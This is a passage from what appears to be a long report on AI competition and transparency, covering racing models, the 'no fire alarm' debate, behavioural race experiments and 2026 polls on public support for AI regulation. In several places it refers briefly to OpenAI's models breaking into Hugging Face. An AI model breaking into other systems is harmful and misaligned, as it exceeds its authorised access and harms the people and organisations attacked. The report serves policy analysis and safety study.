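Kokotajlo no longer thinks that secrecy prevents a race, because he expects rivals to move roughly as fast as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

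Kokotajlo proposes that once a company's models reach a certain score on agreed tests, the company should publish its best internal results. It should also give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to the models it uses internally, publish its reasons for thinking they are safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public. Terrorists would still not get the models' weights. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. He admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he isn't confident in the details.

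One reader objected that American companies would learn a lot from such disclosures because they don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. They could see which research direction works, use the results to raise money, and train their own models on a rival model's answers. Another reader replied that investors and people in the industry already basically know what is happening, whereas the public can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. The second reader also doubted that a company spends more on safety when its rivals are further behind, which is the main benefit secrecy is meant to bring.

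The history of chatbots partly supports the objection, because OpenAI and Anthropic each changed their plans after learning of the other's progress. So Kokotajlo is probably too quick to assume that racing companies have nothing left to learn from each other. But his argument about oversight doesn't depend on that assumption, because a few dozen people are too few to check an AGI even if publicity makes rivals somewhat faster.

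### The missing fire alarm

All these arguments depend on people acting when they see a dangerous capability. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (October 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that they won't. He was writing a year and a half after the AI program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go.

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real participants, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky thinks people don't want to look panicky, so each person stays calm and takes the calm of the others as a sign of safety. In his view,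 smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, and an alarm is useful mainly because everyone who hears it knows they can leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky thinks no advance in AI can do this, because people can always argue about what it means. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. They had good reason to, since researchers don't know in advance which impressive tasks have an easy shortcut, and AI tends to master those tasks first. Experts can't reliably tell when a breakthrough is near either. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky concludes that people will keep disagreeing about how close AGI is until it is almost here, so anyone waiting for a clear signal will wait too long.

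Grace (2021) accepts that embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome it. Even real fire alarms often fail to do so. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room despite both the smoke and a ringing alarm. She thinks that when people do leave, it is often because the alarm woke them up, the noise is unbearable, or someone in authority told them to go.

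She adds that people often come to worry about a danger without any single alarming event. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. Concern about the safety of genetic engineering also began with a few people and grew despite opposition from other scientists. On this view, each capability demonstration helps a little. People may look foolish saying that AI seems scary, but a striking result gives them evidence that doesn't depend on their own fear.

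A reader of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* replied that a lack of alarms can still be a serious problem, because people then never get a shared signal to act. Grace's examples show that concern that builds slowly can be enough, but they don't settle this, because governments had years to deal with the ozone layer. If AI capabilities can change a great deal within months, as they did in 2026, concern that builds slowly may come too late.

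Grace observes that people build fire alarms. Writing a rule long before an emergency doesn't make anyone look frightened, and neither does following it later. Safety frameworks can work this way. Showing that a model has reached a certain level should trigger the promised safeguards, without anyone having to be the first to panic. This only works if the company doesn't rewrite the rule once a model reaches that level.

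### Getting used to each advance

Even a demonstration that frightens people may not frighten them for long. Yudkowsky mentions the old complaint that once a computer can do something, people stop calling it AI. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the arrival of electric light in rural America and guess that the wonder "probably wore off pretty fast". They mean this hopefully, because people went on to do useful things with electricity, but alarm may fade in the same way.

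This argument rests on analogy and everyday experience, and people can also become calmer for good reasons. Someone who has used a chatbot for three years without harm has some reason to worry less about chatbots, but would be wrong to assume that the next system will be equally harmless. People who have grown bored and people who have learned from experience may give the same answer in a poll, so falling alarm doesn't show which group is larger.

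If people do get used to advances, the small steps of iterative deployment may never alarm anyone enough to make them stop. The mathematics results of October 2026 may have caused such alarm because so many arrived at once. Measurements can make a fast change visible even when each release feels like a minor update. In lectures, Christiano cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. According to Infobae, AI systems did about 40% of them acceptably by November 2026, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier.

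### Information without a product

Christiano's test results and Kokotajlo's public scores don't require a company to sell anything. Most of the benefits Christiano and Kokotajlo describe come from people knowing what a model can do. Much of the pressure to compete comes from the product, which wins customers and revenue and lets rivals study the system directly. A company could therefore have outsiders test an unreleased model and publish what they find.

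This wouldn't remove the pressure completely. A high score can still be an attention hazard, and rivals can still see from it that they are behind. A score may also persuade fewer people than a product would. Officials will probably take a model more seriously after watching it do their own work than after reading a number in a report, especially if the company chose which numbers to publish.

Independent testers can help with trust, but only if they can publish their findings. In his November 2026 lectures, Christiano complained that the companies held the most important information. According to Infobae, he said that three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data on how fast AI was progressing, and that they reached a conclusion similar to his but couldn't publish the results.

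## What happens in theory and in experiments when rivals see each other's progress?

Kokotajlo and his critics disagree about whether racing companies would go faster if they could see each other's progress. Researchers can use game theory to study this. They describe a race in a few equations, assume that each racer does what is best for itself, and work out how the danger changes when the racers know more about one another. These models leave out most of what happens inside a company, but they show what the answer depends on.

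### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

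The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is *enmity*, or how bad it is for one team if another wins safely. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point rarely changes the winner. If they range from 0 to 0.5, a weak team without precautions can easily beat a strong, careful one.

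Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. Nobody may know any team's capability, each team may know only its own, or everybody may know everything. In each situation they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The total risk of disaster is then:

| What teams know | Risk if µ is small | Risk if µ is large |
|---|---|---|
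| Nothing | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nµ/((n+1)(en−e+1)), for µ < en−e+1 | (en−e+1)ⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)), for µ < e | (µ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ) − µ/(e(n+1)) + 1 |

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth to assume that teams don't know their own capability, because organisations knew what money and knowledge they had but not how hard AI was to build. This assumption is much less true of companies that use scaling laws to predict their next model, so for them the relevant comparison is between private and public knowledge.

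### Two worked examples

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2 each expect to win half the time if neither knows its own or its rival's capability. A team that gave up a little safety would raise its chance of winning by half that amount, but it would also make its AI more dangerous in the half of cases in which it was going to win anyway. At complete safety the gain and the loss are equal, so both teams take full precautions and the risk is 0%.

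If each team knows its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(en−e+1), which here is half its capability. Strong teams can afford precautions, and weak teams gamble. The stronger team always wins. On average, the stronger of two teams has a capability of 4/3 and so a safety level of 2/3, which leaves a risk of 33%. The formula in the table gives the same result:

2² / (3 × 2²) = 1/3

If all capabilities are public, the leader looks only at the gap between itself and the second team. Its safety level is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.5. With private knowledge the leader would choose a safety level of 0.9, so the risk would be 10%. With public knowledge, the second team sees that it could win by dropping its precautions. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, which makes the risk 70%. Other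 pairs of teams are further apart and much safer, and the average over all pairs is 42%:

1³ / (3 × 2²) − 2/3 + 1 = 5/12

Here publicity is more dangerous than private knowledge. But now halve both numbers, so that enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1. The risk is still 0% if nobody knows anything. With private knowledge it rises to 56%, and with public knowledge it stays at 42%:

1 − 2/(3 × 1.5) = 5/9

0.5³ / (0.5 × 3 × 1²) − 1/(0.5 × 3) + 1 = 5/12

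The risk when teams can see each other's progress stays the same because the leader's safety depends on the gap divided by the enmity. Halving µ halves the typical gap, but halving the enmity also halves the gap the leader needs to feel safe. With lower enmity, the second team gains something from a rival's safe victory, so beyond a certain point it would rather lose than win with a dangerous AI. The leader can see that the second team will stop there.

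With private knowledge, a team can't see whether anyone is close behind, so it has to guard against every rival it might face. Lower enmity helps less here. Strong teams give up part of their advantage for more safety, which brings all the scores close together, so a team can overtake many possible rivals with a small cut in safety. Even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1, chooses a safety level of only 2/3.

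A few more cases show how much depends on the numbers:

| Race | Nobody knows | Own capability only | All public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When ability matters a lot (µ = 10), everyone is fairly safe, but public knowledge of teams' capabilities is about seven times as dangerous as private knowledge. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is unlikely. With public knowledge, teams take big risks whenever the top two are close in capability.

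The last row supports Wasil and colleagues' worry about crowded fields. With e at 1 and µ at 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk in all three situations, most of all when the teams have no information. But with private knowledge and a much higher µ, extra teams lower the risk because they make a weak winner less likely.

### Adding luck

The journal version of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) says in its abstract that the results could help make AI safer if they hold in more realistic models. One unrealistic feature of the model is that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In a race between two teams with a µ of 1, risk under public information falls almost to zero as enmity disappears, but risk under private information never falls below a third. In the private case, even teams that hardly mind losing take large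 risks, because a tiny cut in safety can decide the race.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this model but add chance. Two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. The published paper covers military technologies in general, including biological weapons, while an earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, was about AI. Each state again has a score k, which is its capability minus its safety level. State 1 wins with probability:

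e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not enmity. The number m is the race's *decisiveness*, or how likely a small lead in performance is to win. If m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 77% of the time if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, this model approaches the 2013 one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In less decisive races, luck may wipe out an advantage, so a state has little reason to give up safety for it. They also prove that a race is always at least as safe when no state knows any capabilities, including its own, as when each state knows only its own. Whether making all capabilities public is safer than keeping them private depends on the parameter m. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9 and the parameter µ is 1.44,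 private knowledge is riskier when m is below 6, and public knowledge is riskier when m is above 6.

Publicity has two opposite effects in this model. Rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. Luck weakens the second effect. Two states that know they are level will cut safety only if a small lead is worth having, so they quickly become more careful as luck matters more. A state that knows only that it is weak adjusts much more slowly.

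The danger from publicity may also be small even when it appears. With the values from their main example, the 2013 formulas, which describe an unlimited m, give a risk of about 49% under both private and public knowledge. The threshold of 6 applies to one pair of values, and crossing it doesn't make showing capabilities disastrous. Nobody has measured m for a real AI race.

In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that there is "no information hazard unless the race is highly decisive". They point out that the top AI labs regularly published their results and still invested significantly in safety, which the 2013 model doesn't predict. They also warn readers not to rely too much on any single model, including their own.

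Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race's decisiveness to be low early in a new field and high when a technology improves on an existing one. On that basis, the AI race has probably become more decisive since 2023, because companies now know fairly well how much they gain from more computing power. But OpenAI and Anthropic have each responded when the other moved ahead, so product leads haven't lasted and the race for customers looks only moderately decisive. A race to automate AI research could be far more decisive if the first company to succeed can use its lead to pull further ahead. Demonstrating a good chatbot and demonstrating an automated researcher may therefore have opposite effects on safety, even among the same companies.

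In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality companies that are behind train and test dangerous systems too. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also consider a version in which the loser's precautions count for up to half of total safety. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer and the risk rises. Pollution is similar, because each country pays for all of its own clean-up but shares the benefit.

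Both models also fix who takes part and how capable they are before the race begins, so the only effect of a demonstration they capture is that it reveals a rival's position. They leave out the investor who funds a new company after seeing ChatGPT and the team that learns from a rival's success which method works.

### Choosing how fast to go

So far, each racer has made a single choice, but real companies can change speed many times and react when a rival does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), written after Amodei's September call for pacing, models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing).

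A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, slower than a racing firm moves. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either firm goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk, called the hazard, either stays constant or grows as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold. Two firms that are pacing stay at the threshold together, advancing at speed g.

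A firm's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate called α, and shrinks with its rival's, at a lower rate called β. What happens depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

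These results hold for firms whose decisions depend only on their current positions. The lower cutoff is roughly the growth in profit that two firms give up by pacing together, and the upper cutoff is roughly the growth that a leader gives up by pacing alone while its rival catches up. A firm does better by slowing down when the hazard is higher than the growth it would give up.

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing then becomes possible at a much lower hazard, because firms gain less from racing when the safe speed is close to the racing speed.

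Between the cutoffs, both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can make that happen alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. If the firms were level and both paced, each would earn 0.4. This resembles the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe for governments.

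Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide a new model for a fixed time before releasing it. A firm that has promised to pace can now race in secret and build up a lead before its rival finds out. The rival may then start racing too, but it can't undo the lead. Pacing fails at a low hazard, however short the delay, but can last at a high hazard, however long the delay, because racing isn't worth the danger. At hazards in between, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking models inside the companies.

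This conclusion seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which ignorance is safest. But Armstrong's teams choose only once, so knowing about a close rival can only change how much safety they give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves. Each firm knows that if it speeds up, its rival can see this and do the same, which keeps both slow. Real companies are more like the firms in the newer model, but visibility helps in that model only if the hazard is high enough that both firms want to go slowly.

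Trust between rivals matters too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) opens with this exchange. In its model, firms can stop developing AI but can't start again.

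If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, competing firms advance the technology only up to a certain limit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If each firm learns very slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

Faster detection doesn't always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival is the kind that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms will very probably stop. In between, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can wait and see, and if both wait, neither stops. An early stop becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

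These papers recommend that companies be able to see continuously what their rivals are doing, including when a rival slows down. An ordinary capability demonstration, such as a product launch, shows that a company had reached a certain level by a certain date. It can't show that the company has stopped, and people may reasonably guess that it already has something better.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers much more openness than that. In its model, three companies race from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan's illustrative scenario assumes that racing takes them there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If one rule set the same research effort for all three, chosen to maximise their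 joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. Because these results depend on the assumed figures, they are not forecasts.

Gan finds that the companies would slow to the same pace even without such a rule if each immediately published all its findings about capabilities. No company could get ahead, so none would gain a commercial prize by hurrying. Each company's research would also move all the others forward, so each would take the whole danger into account. Real releases don't achieve this, because they come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. A typical demonstration is even further from this ideal because it reveals the result but not the method, so the company keeps its lead and its rivals learn that the lead exists.

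### A bigger prize or a bigger danger

None of these papers models a demonstration that changes what people believe about the technology itself, but the cutoffs in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* suggest an inference that isn't in the paper. A demonstration should push firms towards racing if it raises the profit they expect from better AI, because both cutoffs rise with α, and towards pacing if it raises the hazard they expect.

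In the earlier example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1. If the hazard is constant at 0.9 whenever a firm is above the threshold, it lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so the firms may race or pace. If a new product then convinces both firms that progress is worth more than they thought, and α rises to 3, the cutoffs become 1 and 1.5 and only racing is possible. If the firms instead see an accident that convinces them the hazard is 1.8, only pacing is possible. If a single event doubles both α, to 4, and the hazard, to 1.8, the cutoffs become 1.5 and 2, and both outcomes are possible again.

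This may help explain why an event such as the Hugging Face break-in, which was evidence of both ability and danger, can alarm everybody without determining what they do next. However, the hazard in the model would end the firms' own profits. An accident that harms strangers and costs the company a fine may frighten the public a great deal but barely change what the company wants to do. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society.

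A demonstration may also raise enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology is so powerful that losing the race would be a serious threat. A state that believes AI is about as important as a new fighter jet has little reason to cut safety, even against a bitter rival. If a demonstration convinces that state that AI will determine who dominates the world, its enmity rises even if it dislikes the rival no more than before.

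### People playing the race

The models assume that racers calculate well and care only about their own payoff. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simple race instead. They recruited participants online between June 2024 and July 2025, and their main analysis covers 338 people.

Each participant played a company and raced against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point for that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

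The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a winner, and only a winner, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The rules give players a strong incentive to take a small risk. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the other player always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, faces a 10% risk of a setback, and expects about 99 points. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, this race is as decisive as possible, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize.

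Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe play. The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. The researchers later added the version with a maximum risk of 10%, where the share was 64%.

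Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if the other player had done so in the round before. In one regression, which also controlled for the player's own last choice and position in the race, a rival's unsafe choice more than doubled the odds. People who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The finding in the paper's title is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though that could also be chance. The link with the rival's last choice is stronger, but it just misses significance in the preregistered type of regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless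 than others. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. They also caution that the regressions don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

The experiment can't show whether seeing a rival's progress makes people more reckless, because every participant saw it. After each round, the screen showed both players' last choices, points, accumulated risk and progress. The researchers varied only the maximum risk. Players tended to follow the other player's unsafe choice with one of their own, and they were more likely to switch to Safe after the other player chose it. These results are equally consistent with visibility spreading recklessness and with it spreading care.

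The stakes were also tiny. The 100-point prize was worth £2, and participants received a fixed £2 plus a bonus of at most £5. A setback cost the winner a small amount of money and harmed nobody else, whereas an AI disaster could hurt rivals and the public. There were only two players, so nobody could join the race after seeing how well it was going. The players also couldn't talk to each other or make an agreement, and they had no investors to answer to. The result shows that people can fall into matching each other's risks in a game that rewards it, but not how strong that tendency is among executives with billions of dollars and their reputations at stake.

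In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested larger groups by having seven language models play the same race with two to five competitors. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and models that chose Unsafe equally often could respond quite differently to a rival's move or to falling behind. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected winnings. Some also changed their choices when the researchers described the same game differently. These results are therefore weak evidence of how larger groups of human rivals would behave.

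Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments should test transparency and monitoring. A simple version would hide the other player's progress in half of the pairs and compare how often players in each half chose Unsafe.

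## Does seeing AI make the public want more caution?

The race models leave out the public, but OpenAI's case for gradual deployment assumes that people who try AI systems will help society regulate them in time. Survey researchers have tested parts of this idea, and their results differ a lot depending on whether people use AI themselves, read about its progress or hear that it has done harm.

### Using AI

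For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia ran an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. All participants did three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to.

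Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that the ChatGPT users would worry more about their jobs and think worse of AI. Instead, the users were no more likely to expect to lose their jobs to technology. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good for themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. But they became more supportive of government retraining programmes. The researchers suggest that people who found the tool useful expected to gain from it but worried about other workers, though they had not registered this explanation in advance.

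Half an hour with a chatbot made people want fewer limits on AI, the opposite of the effect OpenAI's argument depends on. But the participants answered the questions straight after the tasks, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. They had also seen a helpful office assistant from 2023, and watching a model break into a computer network might have affected their views differently.

Another experiment tested how people react when an algorithm makes decisions about them. In February 2023, researchers hired Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and told some that an algorithm had chosen their task and others that a member of staff had. About 1,500 workers completed the last survey, several days after the task. Those told that an algorithm had chosen their task had been less satisfied and had put in less effort, but they had the same views as the other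 workers on letting algorithms help decide on parole, food stamps or police patrols. Even workers whom the algorithm had turned down for a better-paid task were no more opposed to these uses. The algorithm had done nothing impressive, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react to seeing a new capability.

Polls also find that people who use AI like it more. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI and 26% were more anxious. Among people who rarely or never used it, 11% were more hopeful and 58% were more anxious. Some of this gap must exist because hopeful people are more likely to use AI. Navigator, which also publishes advice on political messages, doesn't name a sponsor for the poll.

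However, people can like AI and still want it regulated. In the same poll, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, almost as many as the 66% of all respondents. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, half of the respondents to an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society.

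### Reading about its progress

Reading about AI changed the Mechanical Turk workers' opinions more than having an algorithmic boss did. Their task was to rate eight expert comments, which the researchers had also varied. Some workers read mostly hopeful comments about AI, some read mostly gloomy ones, and the rest read about fashion. Days later, they took a survey that seemed to come from a different employer. Those who had read mostly hopeful comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion readers to support using algorithms to decide where to look for illegal building work, and those who had read mostly gloomy comments were 8 points less likely. Views on using algorithms for parole hardly changed.

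*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most participants read a short statement by an invented politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy. In the group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 points and a balanced one by 4 points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. But about two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups.

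Forecasts of fast progress seem to have even less effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. The researchers told three groups that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. The forecasts barely changed what people wanted the government to do. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job, perhaps because people found it easier to believe.

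If people ignore forecasts because they don't believe them, a demonstration might persuade them. The closest test is an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), summarised by Battiston and colleagues, in which workers watched videos of a language model doing their most frequent work task. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Battiston and colleagues treat this as a study of how a threat to people's own jobs changes their politics, so support for restrictions presumably rose.

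The British ChatGPT users reacted very differently, although both groups saw a language model do office work or something like it. One possible reason is that the British participants controlled the tool, while the workers who watched the videos saw something that could replace them. That is a guess, and the two experiments differed in many other ways.

None of these experiments showed people a frontier model doing something no AI had done before. A newer one, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026), probably won't either. Its videos explain how technology can replace workers or make them more productive, so they are closer to economics lessons than to demonstrations of AI. The experiment was registered for June 2026 with 1,500 planned participants, and the registry lists no results.

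### Hearing of harm

Stories of harm may be more persuasive, though the evidence is rougher. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to small groups of conservatives and liberals, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. The first version of the messages cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

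For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them. This fits the idea that people are more easily convinced by an event than by what an executive says.

But Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, adding an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction. The firm was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules, and its summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a client. Participants had already supported all six proposed policies in the first round, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. So the break-in seems to have had more effect on what people feared than on what they wanted the government to do.

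A long discussion can also shift people's views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence. The audience's median estimate of that risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. The audience chose to attend and started at 50%, which makes it very unlike the general public, so the size of the shift can't be applied to voters.

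Information about harm can also affect what people plan to do at work. In a preregistered experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, a video about AI replacing workers reduced the managers' stated willingness to adopt and promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect for a short video. A video about productivity had no significant effect on average. However, being cautious about using AI is different from wanting companies to stop training frontier models.

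### Before and after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked elected officials in American counties, cities and townships the same questions in 2022 and 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% of 524 respondents to 74% of 504. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share of officials who expected AI to have a bad effect overall by 2100 rose from 35% to 55%.

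ChatGPT probably contributed to this, but the survey can't show how much. It had no comparison group of officials who hadn't heard about ChatGPT. Between the two surveys, companies also released GPT-4, the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and chatbots from Microsoft and Google. Officials may have reacted to what these systems could do, to other people's warnings about them, or to seeing colleagues take up the subject. Some of the change may also come from differences in who chose to answer each survey. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

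The second survey took place only weeks before the British experiment in which using ChatGPT made people less keen on limits. Both results can be right. Many officials may have known ChatGPT mainly from the news, and they were thinking about AI's effects on their communities and the country over decades, while the British participants had just used ChatGPT to save themselves some work.

Hatz and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect more jumps in support for regulation as AI advances. Polls of the general public in 2026 only partly match this expectation.

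### The polls of 2026

Most Americans already wanted more AI regulation at the start of the year. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March. In the survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. Over the next ten years, 42% expected AI to be bad for the country and 17% expected it to be good.

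A few polls asked the same question before and after the September 2026 calls for a slowdown, and most people's basic views had changed little. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October thought AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same as in August 2025. In Navigator's polls, the share who wanted more regulation rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. That is a modest increase for ten months that included the withholding of Claude Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in and the September warnings.

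The importance people gave to AI changed much more. Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, then faster, to 16% in September and 21% in October. The timing fits both the September warnings and the campaign for the November elections, in which candidates were arguing about AI and the data centres that run it.

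These results are compatible, because a poll that counts how many people agree can't easily show whether those people now care more. Someone who told a pollster in 2025 that AI might get out of control could be far more worried a year later and still give the same answer.

### Slower than now, faster than China

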